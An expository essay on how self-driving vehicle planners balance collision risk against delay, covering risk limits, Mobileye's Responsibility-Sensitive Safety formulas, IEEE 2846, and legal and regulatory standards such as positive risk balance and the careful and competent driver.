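The published limits are large partly because they apply to events less serious than a collision. Huang and colleagues count near-collisions, and *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* counts breaches of a safety margin. The estimates also leave out some dangers, since Huang and colleagues assume that the sensors locate every car perfectly. A thousand simulated trials can distinguish a 1% limit from a 20% limit, but they would almost certainly produce no collisions if the rate were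 2.5 in 10 million.

The planners can't calculate such small risks anyway. To save time, the 2019 planner sets the probability of any predicted event rarer than 1 in 10,000 to zero, a cut-off 400 times the allowance per decision. The average overestimate in *RADIUS*, 0.007, is about 29,000 times the allowance. A planner with an error that large would reject nearly every manoeuvre close to other traffic.

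The delay needed to meet a very low risk limit depends heavily on the assumed shape of the uncertainty. For example, if the planner predicts an oncoming car's position with a standard deviation of 2 m, that shape affects how far beyond the predicted position the planner must keep clear.

| Risk limit | Margin if errors follow a normal distribution | Margin if only mean and variance are known |
|---|---|---|
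| 5% | 3.3 m | 8.7 m |
| 1% | 4.7 m | 20 m |
| 0.1% | 6.2 m | 63 m |
| 2.5 in 10 million | 10 m | 4 km |

With a normal distribution, tightening the risk limit from 1% to 2.5 in 10 million lengthens the gap the vehicle needs by about 5 m, which an oncoming car at 54 km/h covers in a third of a second. Without that assumption, the vehicle needs a 4 km gap and will never turn. Real drivers don't follow a normal distribution at such low probabilities, because one in a few thousand may be looking at a phone. The engineer who picks the distribution therefore decides how long passengers wait, even if a regulator has fixed the limit.

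### When no trajectory meets the limit

If every trajectory exceeds the limit, the vehicle stops and stays where it is, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. This can happen in dense traffic because predictions become less certain further ahead, so the areas that other road users might occupy can grow until they cover every way forward. Geisslinger and colleagues conclude that a self-driving vehicle must accept some residual risk to drive at all.

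Delay can become intolerable well before the vehicle freezes completely. If cars arrive at random at an average rate of *q* per second, the average wait for a gap of at least *g* seconds is

(e^(q·g) − 1 − q·g) / q.

When one car passes every six seconds on average, a driver who needs a 6-second gap waits about 4 seconds. A 12-second gap takes 26 seconds, a 24-second gap takes five minutes and a 36-second gap takes 40 minutes. A tighter risk limit that adds a few seconds to the required gap can therefore add little delay at a quiet junction but leave the vehicle stuck at a busy one.

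Liu and colleagues tested their planner on a simulated kilometre of crowded three-lane highway. With a risk limit of 0.05, the car reached the end in 80.3% of 10,000 runs, crashed in 0.8% and stopped early in 18.9%. A more cautious planner, which avoided anywhere within five standard deviations of another car's predicted position, never crashed but stopped in 39% of runs. A third planner had no stopping manoeuvre and kept its speed while it searched for an acceptable plan. It crashed in 74.4% of runs, partly because it also checked for collisions only at separate moments.

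The researchers record the early stops as safe, and by their definition a stationary vehicle always meets the limit. The definition covers the risk that the vehicle hits something, but not the risk that it is hit from behind, which matters on a highway. A limit that counted both risks might rule out both stopping and driving on, and the planner would still have to do one of them.

### Maximum acceptable risk

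Geisslinger and colleagues deal with this case by ranking the options. Their algorithm generates many trajectories and calculates the risk of each as the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. Harm depends on factors such as speed, mass and angle of impact, and on whether the person is inside a vehicle. The researchers fitted this relationship to American crash data.

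The algorithm then sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. From lowest to highest, these are trajectories that are physically impossible, those that lead to a collision, those that exceed a *maximum acceptable risk*, and valid ones. The algorithm always chooses from the highest level that contains a trajectory. In the paper's example, overtaking a cyclist exceeds the maximum, so the vehicle stays behind. If staying behind exceeded it too, the vehicle would take the least risky trajectory available instead of freezing.

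Below the maximum risk, the algorithm still minimizes a weighted sum of terms for risk, mobility and comfort, so the limit doesn't replace the weights. Above it, the algorithm minimizes risk alone and will add any amount of delay for the smallest reduction. Delay therefore affects the choice between trajectories just below the maximum but not between those just above it, even though their risks may be almost the same.

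How the algorithm combines risk over time also affects what the limit means. For each road user, it takes the highest risk at any moment of the trajectory, because the risks at successive moments aren't independent. This can understate the total risk, while adding up the risks from every moment can overstate it. With a risk of 0.1% at each of 20 moments and equal harm throughout, the total is between 0.1% and 2%, and the algorithm uses 0.1%.

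Geisslinger and colleagues don't set a value for the maximum acceptable risk, which they think society should agree on and which may differ between countries. They suggest the current safety of human drivers as a first indication, but expect the public to demand considerably more safety from a machine. A follow-up, *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), tries to quantify an accepted risk by comparing self-driving vehicles with other means of transport. This comparison gives society a starting point, though people may accept a risk on a motorcycle that they would refuse in a taxi. In the paper's 2,000 simulated scenarios, lower limits reduced the risk of the chosen trajectories.

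### Ranking rules instead of weighing them

In the rulebooks that Censi and colleagues introduced in 2019, the designer ranks rules instead of weighting them. Two rules may have equal rank or no ranking relative to each other. A rule can express a law, such as keeping in lane, or a preference, such as arriving soon. Each rule measures how badly a trip violates it, with zero for full compliance. One trip is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

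If avoiding collisions ranks above progress, no amount of time saved can make up for a worse collision. This ranking works well for judging completed trips. Most trips end without a collision, so they tie on the top rule and we can compare them using the lower rules.

If safety has strict priority over progress, progress affects the choice only when two options are exactly equally safe. Such ties are rare when a planner has to choose before it knows the outcome, because it must compare risks. On the street with parked cars, driving at 10 km/h carries a slightly lower collision risk than driving at 19 km/h, and 6 km/h a slightly lower risk still. A vehicle that puts any reduction in risk ahead of any amount of progress will therefore drive as slowly as it can, or never leave the kerb.

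Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, solves this by giving each rule a risk measure ρ and a threshold γ. The violation that counts for a trajectory τ is

max{ρ(τ) − γ, 0}.

All trajectories below the threshold tie at zero, so the choice between them can depend on lower-ranked rules. In her example, a car approaches a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 m ahead. The probabilities are illustrative and include the chance that a pedestrian takes a slowing car as an invitation to cross.

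| Option | Chance that a pedestrian steps out | Impact speed if one does | Lower-ranked rules violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 54 km/h | 0.1% | 54 km/h | none |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 48 km/h | traffic flow |
| Brake hard to a stop | 2% | no collision | traffic flow, comfort |
| Move over 1 m at 54 km/h | 0.1% | no collision | lane keeping |

Avoiding collisions ranks first and lane keeping second. Without limits, the car should brake to a standstill, since that avoids every collision and keeps it in its lane. It would then stop for every group of people on a pavement. With a limit of 0.1% on collision risk, the car should hold its speed, because doing so meets the limit and violates nothing else. If the limit is slightly lower, the car should stop or move over, depending on how far the designer lets it leave the lane.

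The choice of risk measure can also change which trajectory is best. If the designer considers only the worst possible impact and tolerates an impact at 50 km/h, the gentle slowdown becomes the best choice, even though it makes a pedestrian ten times as likely to step out. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best under every measure and threshold.

She also notes that a chance constraint is a special case of her method, with a safety limit on the top level and performance below it. Adding a threshold to a strict ranking therefore brings back the problem of minimising travel time within a risk limit, which contains an exchange rate between risk and travel time. She suggests that a regulator could write the rulebook and a vehicle's designer could add the risk measures and thresholds. The designer would then decide how much delay results from the regulator's decision to put safety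 before progress.

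## Can stated assumptions about other road users replace estimates of risk?

A planner with a risk limit must estimate probabilities much smaller than it can calculate reliably. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) doesn't need these estimates. Engineers state the worst behaviour the vehicle should expect from other road users, such as how hard the car in front might brake, and the vehicle always keeps enough room to cope with it.

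*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* gives a practical reason for working this way. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once per million hours of driving, and Mobileye expects the public to want machines to be a thousand times safer. Proving that by test driving would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again whenever they changed the planner.

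### From a safe distance to a guarantee

The simplest case is one car following another. Many driver-assistance systems rely on time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) shows that this measure can fail badly. If a car at 10 m/s follows one at 9.99 m/s, a system that brakes two seconds before a predicted collision won't react until the gap is 2 cm, which is far too late if the front car brakes.

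RSS therefore defines the safe distance by supposing that the front car brakes at the worst moment:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b) − v_f²/(2·B).

Here *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car might accelerate at up to *a*, and it will then brake at *b* or more. The front car might brake at up to *B*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

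Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 m/s². A response time of 0.5 s gives

7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 ≈ 26 m.

A response time of 1 s gives about 38 m.

When the gap is shorter than *d*, the situation is dangerous and the rear car must make a proper response. It may accelerate at up to *a* during the response time. It must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it mustn't set off while the situation is still dangerous. The front car must never brake harder than *B*.

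The proof that the rear car never hits the front one works by induction. Before two cars can collide, the gap between them must shrink to the safe distance, which the formula defines as just long enough for a proper response to prevent a collision. The response ends with either a safe gap or a stationary rear car, and the same argument then applies to the next dangerous situation.

Further definitions extend the argument to cars alongside, junctions and pedestrians. Two cars on the same road are in a dangerous situation only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The vehicle calculates its response to each road user separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. If someone else breaks the rules, the vehicle must also take evasive action when it can do so without causing another accident. Mobileye proves that if everyone followed these rules, nobody would collide.

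Real drivers won't always behave as assumed, as *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) points out, so a single vehicle gets only the narrower guarantee that it never *causes* a collision. A car boxed in on a highway can't prevent its neighbour from swerving into it. A vehicle may also approach a pedestrian waiting at a red light at normal speed. If she steps out closer than the safe distance, the vehicle hits her but isn't responsible under RSS, so it can keep the guarantee and still injure someone who made a mistake.

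The guarantee also assumes working brakes and sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that universal compliance would eliminate at least 99% of accidents, but they get this figure by assuming that equipment and perception fail in fewer than 1% of dangerous situations.

### How the parameters affect road capacity

If every car keeps exactly the safe distance, the formula also determines how many cars a lane can carry. The table below shows the effect of changing one parameter at a time in the 15 m/s example, assuming each car is 5 m long.

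| Parameters | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Response time 0.5 s, own braking 4 m/s², front braking 8 m/s² | 25.7 m | 1,760 |
| Response time 1 s | 38.1 m | 1,250 |
| Own braking 6 m/s² | 15.0 m | 2,700 |
| Front braking 10 m/s² | 28.5 m | 1,610 |
| Front car can stop instantly | 39.8 m | 1,210 |

In light traffic, the longer response time adds little delay. A car that follows 38 m behind another instead of 26 m arrives 0.8 seconds later, however long the trip. But if 1,500 cars an hour want to use the lane, it can carry them all only with the shorter response time. With the longer one, about 250 cars are queuing after an hour, and a driver who joins them waits 12 minutes, so most of the delay falls on people further back.

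At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the original parameters give a safe distance of 79 m, but Mobileye notes that highway drivers often keep much less than 45 m. An engineer could reduce the distance to 45 m by raising the vehicle's own braking from 4 to about 5.6 m/s². The vehicle would then have to brake at least that hard in every dangerous situation, which is less comfortable and not always possible on a wet road.

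### Pedestrians the car can't see

A car can't respond to a pedestrian hidden behind a van, so RSS requires it to assume that someone might be there, moving at any speed up to a stated limit. The limit depends on the place and on who has priority. On a residential street, pedestrians normally have priority, but on a fast road with a pavement, the car may assume that nobody will run out.

A simplified calculation shows how the assumed pedestrian speed determines the speed of the car. Suppose a pedestrian steps out at speed *u* and has to cover a sideways distance *w* to reach the car's path. The car won't run into her if it can either stop short of her path or get past before she reaches it. One of these is always possible if

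v ≤ 2b·(w/u − ρ).

The table uses *w* = 1.5 m, a response time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s².

| Assumed pedestrian speed | Highest car speed | Time for 200 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h (walking) | 25 km/h | 29 s |
| 6 km/h | 17 km/h | 42 s |
| 8 km/h | 8 km/h | 95 s |
| 10 km/h (running) | 2 km/h | 7 min |

On a street lined with parked cars, an autonomous car can drive at a normal speed if it allows for people walking out from between them, but it barely moves if it allows for people running out. Mobileye's paper avoids this slowdown by letting the car assume that a hidden pedestrian won't suddenly enter its path.

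The paper treats hidden vehicles in a similar way. On a highway, the car ahead may swerve at the last moment and reveal a stationary one. At 30 m/s, even a car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 m to stop, so a vehicle that allowed for a hidden stationary car would always stay at least that far back. Mobileye rejects this requirement because ordinary drivers routinely follow more closely. The vehicle may assume that the car ahead has kept a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If that assumption is wrong, the vehicle may hit the stationary car, and RSS may hold neither of them responsible. The danger counts as unreasonable mainly because guarding against it would slow traffic.

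### Ice, hills and worn brakes

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examined how the formula applies on real roads. Weast worked at Intel, which owned Mobileye and funded the research, so this criticism came from people trying to improve RSS.

Their main objection is that nobody knows the true values of the parameters. The vehicle's own braking depends on the road surface and the slope. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a car can brake at 4.9 m/s² on the flat but only 3.9 m/s² down a 10% slope, slightly less than the example above assumes. Brakes also fade when hot, and a car in a bend has less grip available for braking because it needs some for turning. The front car may have better tyres than usual. In snow, it may brake on a cleared strip while the car behind slides on ice half a metre to the side.

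They calculated safe distances for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a response time of 0.5 s, using the worst case within each range of braking. In every row below, the front car brakes at 0.7–1.0 g, where 1 g is 9.8 m/s².

| Rear car's braking | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 0.6–1.0 g | 41 m |
| 0.3–0.4 g | 100 m |
| 0.1–0.3 g | 338 m |
| 0.05–0.1 g | 695 m |

A vehicle that always allowed for ice would leave a gap of hundreds of metres on a dry summer day. Sensor errors are also a problem, because any reading could be badly wrong and there is always some chance of several bad readings in a row. A proof that relies on correct measurements therefore can't hold with certainty.

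Mobileye's original paper already allowed different parameters for wet roads, ice and snow. Koopman and colleagues extend this idea with "micro-ODDs". They divide a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which it may drive, into many small domains, such as flat dry highway at 54–56 mph. Engineers can prove the vehicle safe within each domain and test the worst case on a track. The vehicle then selects a domain based on its estimate of its surroundings. Beside parked cars, it might drive normally in the middle of the night, more slowly when children are nearby, and extremely slowly once a ball rolls into the road.

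This proposal reintroduces probability. Suppose the vehicle estimates a 1% chance of ice ahead. If it chooses the dry domain and follows at 41 m, but the road is icy and the safe distance is 338 m, it is nearly 300 m too close. If it always chooses the icy domain, it holds up traffic needlessly 99 times out of 100. Someone must set the probability at which it switches, and so decide how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk. Koopman and colleagues accept that they might seem to be "just shuffling uncertainty around". They reply that the uncertainty now affects only the choice of domain, where engineers can deal with it separately from the proof. That seems a real improvement, but they left the mathematics of switching to future work.

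### Mobileye's proposal to regulators

Mobileye has said since 2017 that the parameters control a trade-off. Assuming that the front car can brake harder covers more of what might happen, but makes the vehicle more defensive. The company argues that regulators should set these values, because the values define what any driver may assume about other people.

Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023) compares choosing these assumptions to setting speed limits. One country might require longer gaps, while another might prefer vehicles that fit more smoothly into traffic. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest that data from cars' cameras and maps could help regulators set suitable rules for each road and identify school zones automatically.

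Dagan (2019), then a Mobileye executive, describes RSS as a digital version of the social contract between drivers. Traffic law leaves drivers to negotiate much among themselves, such as lane changes, and without shared rules the outcome would depend on how much each driver valued time and feared risk. He thinks explicit parameters would also help accident investigators, who could check whether each vehicle had kept to them.

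There is a good case for making this choice in public, because a company that chose its own parameters could assume gentler braking and offer faster trips while other road users bore part of the risk. Mobileye has a commercial interest in the proposal, which would turn its own model into law, but a regulator could limit the assumptions without requiring anyone to use RSS.

Mobileye also presents RSS as an alternative to lowering speed limits. *Vision Zero* points out that cutting a limit from 50 to 30 km/h increases travel time by 66%, and proposes that cars instead brake gently whenever their drivers get too close. This avoids delay in light traffic, but on a busy road the required gaps reduce capacity. Whether RSS preserves traffic flow therefore depends on its parameters.

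### What IEEE 2846 prescribes

The engineering body IEEE has turned part of this idea into a standard. According to *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Weast led the working group, and Intel contributed RSS as a starting point. The group set out to define a formal model of safe decisions, but the standard it published in April 2022, *Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems* (IEEE, 2022), is narrower, as the title suggests.

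IEEE 2846 lists the minimum set of assumptions that a safety model must include in each of several driving scenarios. When one car follows another, the model must include a limit on how hard the front car might brake. When a pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk, it must include limits on quantities such as the pedestrian's speed, acceleration and how quickly they can change direction. An amendment, 2846a-2025, adds scenarios such as merging lanes.

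IEEE 2846 doesn't tell the vehicle how to drive, and *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that it leaves regulators or manufacturers to refine the assumptions. Two companies could both follow the standard while one assumed braking of 6 m/s² and the other 10 m/s². The standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction, according to IEEE's working group page, *ADS Behavioral Safety*, and it doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard has no procedure for checking conformity and doesn't guarantee that two conforming vehicles will be safe around each other.

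A companion document from 2024, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on finding suitable values. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* suggests checking them by running the safety model with the chosen values and comparing its output with performance targets, which someone still has to choose. When the standard was nearly ready, IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) reported that the only assumptions about other road users in any regulation were German rules on what to assume about the car in front.

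### Values from recorded traffic

Researchers have tried to find the parameters by measuring how people behave. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, used nearly three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, where the speed limit was 50 km/h. They looked for four scenarios from IEEE 2846 and recorded the most extreme behaviour in each.

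In 328 cases of one car following another, the front car never braked harder than about 2 m/s². With that value in the earlier 15 m/s example, the RSS formula gives a safe distance of zero because it compares only the places where the two cars stop, an error that Koopman and colleagues had found. If the rear car can brake harder than the front car, it can hit the front car while both are slowing, even when its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. Their corrected formula gives a safe distance of 1.5 m.

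A gap of 1.5 m at 54 km/h is not safe. If the front car did brake at 8 m/s², the rear car would hit it while travelling about 19 km/h faster. The problem lies in the data, because three hours of normal driving probably contain no emergency stops, and the hardest braking on record can only increase as researchers collect more video.

The figures for pedestrians have another limitation. In 4,416 cases of pedestrians beside a car's path, none moved sideways faster than 0.22 m/s, but this scenario includes only people whose paths never cross the car's. People who step into the road are counted in a different scenario. Using the lower figure in a planner therefore requires knowing in advance that the pedestrian won't cross.

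*SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how traffic will move, uses separate RSS parameters for highways and cities, with a response time of 0.8 s on highways. It estimates acceleration and braking from driving data instead of using fixed values, partly to avoid excessive caution. In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) go further and learn from real traffic how drivers share responsibility for avoiding collisions. If people usually make room for a merging car, the vehicle can expect some help instead of assuming the worst case.

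Both methods should produce vehicles that fit in better with human traffic, though they also learn from impatient drivers. Certad and colleagues cite a study that compared RSS parameters in the CARLA simulator and found that assertive driving could be the most useful while staying within the safety boundaries. That result depends on assumptions about how the simulated road users behave.

### The exchange rate inside a parameter

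Choosing a parameter commits the regulator to a view about delay and risk. In the pedestrian example, assuming 6 km/h instead of 5 km/h adds 13 seconds to the drive along a 200 m street. At the official American prices used earlier, that delay is worth accepting for one passenger if it prevents at least one death in about 170 million such drives. To find out whether it does, the regulator would have to estimate how often people step out at speeds between 5 and 6 km/h, and how many of them a car would kill.

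An assumption also creates a sharp threshold, like the maximum acceptable risk in the previous section. If the regulator assumes that pedestrians move no faster than 5 km/h, the car accepts any delay to protect someone moving at 4.9 km/h but none to protect someone moving at 5.1 km/h, although slowing for walkers also makes a collision with a runner less severe.

Stated assumptions still have a large practical advantage, because the vehicle no longer has to calculate a probability of 2.5 in 10 million while it waits to turn left. Experts can estimate the risks beforehand with data from many fleets, and everyone can see which assumptions they chose. RSS can also work alongside a scoring function, which chooses among the trajectories that RSS allows.

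But the experts can't avoid choosing an acceptable level of risk. IEEE defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". A large enough fleet will eventually provide the data to measure a rate for almost any behaviour, including children sprinting out from behind vans. If the vehicle had to allow for all these behaviours, it would drive at walking pace or slower. Someone has to decide how rare a behaviour must be before the vehicle may ignore it, and the standard's definition doesn't give a number.

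## What do law and safety standards accept as reasonable risk and reasonable delay?

The law has long required drivers to be reasonable about rare dangers, without stating how rare a danger must be before they may ignore it. Safety standards for self-driving vehicles mostly take the same approach. They rely on three criteria: absence of unreasonable risk, positive risk balance, and the careful and competent driver.

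### Absence of unreasonable risk

ISO 26262, an international standard on malfunctions in road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, the engineer Koopman and the law professor Widen (2024) explain that risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and that harm means injury to people. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in a given context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Another standard, ISO 21448, extends the definition to vehicles that have no fault but still behave dangerously, for instance because their sensors miss something.

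The law also uses this criterion. American regulators can order a recall when a defect poses an unreasonable risk. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require manufacturers to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users.

None of these texts gives a number. Under ISO 26262, manufacturers usually assess hazards one at a time, and the standard doesn't explicitly require them to add up the results. Suppose a vehicle has 1,000 hazards, each causing one injury per 100 million hours. Each looks negligible, but together they cause an injury every 100,000 hours, which is half the human rate given earlier. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding up the risks. But it leaves the definition of acceptable risk to the safety case, the developer's structured argument, backed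 by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough.

ISO 26262 doesn't count delay as harm, so a vehicle that holds up a hundred cars for an hour has done nothing unsafe under the standard unless somebody gets hurt. Delay can still affect what people consider reasonable. Mobileye rejects some precautions mainly because they would slow traffic, and the definition neither supports nor forbids that reasoning. Some respondents to the British government's request for views on safety principles objected that the criterion could be too vague to apply, according to the Department for Transport's summary of responses, *Automated vehicles* (2026).

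### Positive risk balance

A German government ethics commission proposed a more measurable criterion in 2017. The commission's second rule allows automated vehicles to be licensed only if they promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Its third rule accepts the risk that technology can't remove, as long as the overall balance is positive. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that the German car industry in particular has since adopted this criterion as its guide to acceptable safety.

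There is a strong case for this criterion. If automated vehicles kill 900 people over a distance in which human drivers would have killed 1,000, they save 100 lives. The criterion gives each of those lives equal weight and doesn't require automated vehicles to be perfect on roads where some people drive drunk. It also prevents a company from justifying extra deaths now by promising to save more people later.

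The number it provides compares the vehicle with human drivers, so it depends on which drivers the analyst chooses. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the Turnpike, the safest. A vehicle that drove only on the Turnpike could therefore look much safer than the average Pennsylvania driver, even if it drove no better than the other drivers on the Turnpike.

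People also disagree about how large the improvement should be. Koopman and Widen cite a report by Kalra and Groves that popularised the idea that a 10% improvement is enough. They also cite research by Liu and colleagues (2018) in which four to five times as safe was only tolerable and a hundred times as safe was broadly acceptable.

Even a large safety improvement takes a long time to prove. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on Britain's draft safety principles, cites Waymo research that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles. American drivers average about one death per 74 million miles, so they would probably have caused no more than one death over that distance. That is too few for the research to establish much about deaths, though it is good evidence about injuries.

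Positive risk balance does not account for delay. A fleet that never leaves its depot meets the criterion because it causes no collisions. A fleet that is much safer than human drivers could drive faster and still meet it. By the rule of thumb that fatal crashes rise with the fourth power of speed, a fleet half as deadly as human drivers could drive 19% faster before it lost its safety advantage.

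### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 compares an automated vehicle with a good driver rather than an average one. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland had considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and a driver safer than average. The people they consulted agreed only that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general.

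The Act requires the government to publish a Statement of Safety Principles. These principles must aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads are safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. The second aim amounts to a positive risk balance for the whole country.

A United Nations draft regulation from January 2026 uses a similar driver as a benchmark. Its central principle is that automated driving systems should be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026).

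The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It didn't set one because it expects early British deployments to produce too little data and because collision rates vary by road. British drivers average one death per 192 million miles. At that rate, a pilot fleet covering 5 million miles a year would average one death every 38 years, so a regulator could learn almost nothing from a target for deaths when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle.

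The draft Statement describes behaviour instead. Members of the public who discussed the standard in six workshops also tended to define good driving by what drivers do, and one suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar benchmark for automated lane keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

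None of the ten draft principles mentions progress or traffic flow, although this criterion could easily cover delay, since a competent driver also has to get through a junction. The principles require vehicles to be predictable, adapt to conditions and interact safely with others. They address delay only indirectly, because the first principle requires vehicles to follow the Highway Code, which advises drivers not to hold up a long queue and to pull in where it is safe so that others can pass.

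### Does traffic law already contain the balance?

D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that engineers don't need a new standard because traffic law, including court decisions, already provides one. They see this law as a social contract between road users that reflects "the balance between safety and mobility that society demands" because legislators and judges have refined it over many years. They argue that a vehicle that meets its duty of care to every road user has done what both law and ethics require, and doesn't have to work out which outcome would be best for society.

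The vehicle must never breach its duty to one person in order to protect another. It may break a specific traffic rule only to avoid an imminent collision that it can't avoid lawfully. American courts accept such violations as necessary when the danger is real and immediate, so saving time doesn't justify one. Where a rule calls for judgement, the vehicle should choose manoeuvres that improve its own progress or other people's, as long as they don't create an unreasonable risk. For example, it may cross into the opposite lane to pass a double-parked van when that is reasonably safe.

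The planner applies the duty of care by keeping a minimum distance around the vehicle, which depends on speed, road surface and the behaviour it can reasonably expect from others. D'Amato and colleagues think the following distance in Mobileye's RSS model is considerably longer than the law requires. They warn that too large a distance may delay the vehicle and deprive it of ways to avoid a collision.

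The approach has an advantage for governments, because a fleet that always obeys the law would slow down as soon as a speed limit was lowered, while human drivers often ignore the change. D'Amato and colleagues accept that strict obedience may reduce mobility somewhat. If a developer thinks a rule causes delay without improving safety, they want the developer to raise the problem with regulators instead of programming the vehicle to break the rule.

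Traffic law may not contain a balance between safety and delay that is precise enough to program. A speed limit is a number, but not always one that anybody chose by weighing the two. American engineers have traditionally started from the speed that 85% of drivers don't exceed, so the legal limit partly reflects how people already drive. When legislatures have set limits themselves, they have chosen different ones, as the states did in 1987.

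The speed limit is also only a maximum. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for state traffic laws, forbids driving faster than is "reasonable and prudent" given the actual and potential hazards. On any street with parked cars, one potential hazard is a child running out from behind one, but the Code doesn't specify what speed is low enough to allow for that.

Laws against impeding traffic limit how slowly people may drive. California's Vehicle Code forbids driving so slowly as to "impede or block the normal and reasonable movement of traffic", unless the low speed is necessary for safe operation, because of a gradient, or to comply with the law. This shows that lawmakers count delaying other people as a wrong. But the safety exception again raises the question of how much risk is reasonable, because whether a low speed beside the parked cars is necessary depends on the assumed distance at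 which a child could appear ahead.

British driving tests penalise delay more directly. Examiners can mark a learner down for "undue hesitation", such as waiting at a junction when it was safe to go. A learner can pass with up to 15 minor faults but fails for a single serious one. An examiner might record a minor fault if the learner missed one safe gap, and a serious fault if the learner missed several while a queue formed. This requires the examiner to know which gaps were safe, and an engineer has to program that judgement.

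Britain may apply this judgement to automated vehicles. The Department for Transport says that Britain's driving test agency and vehicle approval authority have adapted the examiners' framework for these vehicles, at first for pilot schemes. If the adapted version keeps the fault for undue hesitation, an automated vehicle could do badly because it waits too long, even if it never comes close to a collision.

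These rules penalise driving too fast or too slowly but leave a wide range between. On a 200 m street with a 25 mph limit, a vehicle could take from 18 seconds at the limit to two minutes at walking pace, and a court might find most of those speeds lawful in some circumstances. The choice between 17 and 12 mph outside a school, a difference of 11 seconds, falls well inside that range. D'Amato and colleagues make a good case that a vehicle doesn't need to compare the value of different people's lives. Their argument is less successful for ordinary delay, because they tell the engineer to avoid "unreasonable risk" without saying how much risk that is.

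### How Waymo decides whether to release new software

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe how Waymo, their employer, tries to decide whether a new version of its driving system is free of unreasonable risk. Before releasing it, the company reviews twelve criteria, from cybersecurity to how the vehicle behaves near pedestrians and cyclists.

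For some criteria, Waymo predicts the number of collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares it with an adjusted human benchmark. The prediction draws on real collisions and on simulations of how near misses might have ended. Other criteria concern particular situations. In collision-avoidance tests, another road user creates a conflict, and Waymo compares the system's response with a reference such as its model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. Vehicles must also pass tests on traffic rules, and staff investigate individual faults by asking how badly each could plausibly have ended.

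Waymo doesn't combine the results in a formula, because Favarò and colleagues think nobody can yet add up such different risks reliably. The person responsible for each method reports to a committee of senior staff, which advises a safety board. No criterion automatically outranks the others, but a single event can stop a release, and Waymo says this has happened. The board can also approve a version with restrictions, such as a cap on total mileage or a gradual introduction in each city.

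This process can catch problems that a total would hide. A version with an excellent collision rate might still drive through a school crossing in one unusual situation, and a reviewer could object to that however rare it was. But outsiders can't tell how much weight each result received.

The sixth criterion, "Impeded Progress", covers improper stops, slowing and strandings, in which staff have to retrieve the vehicle. Waymo compares their predicted frequency or duration with target rates. It considers stops near high-speed routes, delays to other vehicles, trips the vehicle can't complete and any contribution to collisions. Obstruction therefore counts in the decision even when nobody is hurt. The criterion doesn't mention the extra minutes a passenger spends on a slow but uneventful trip.

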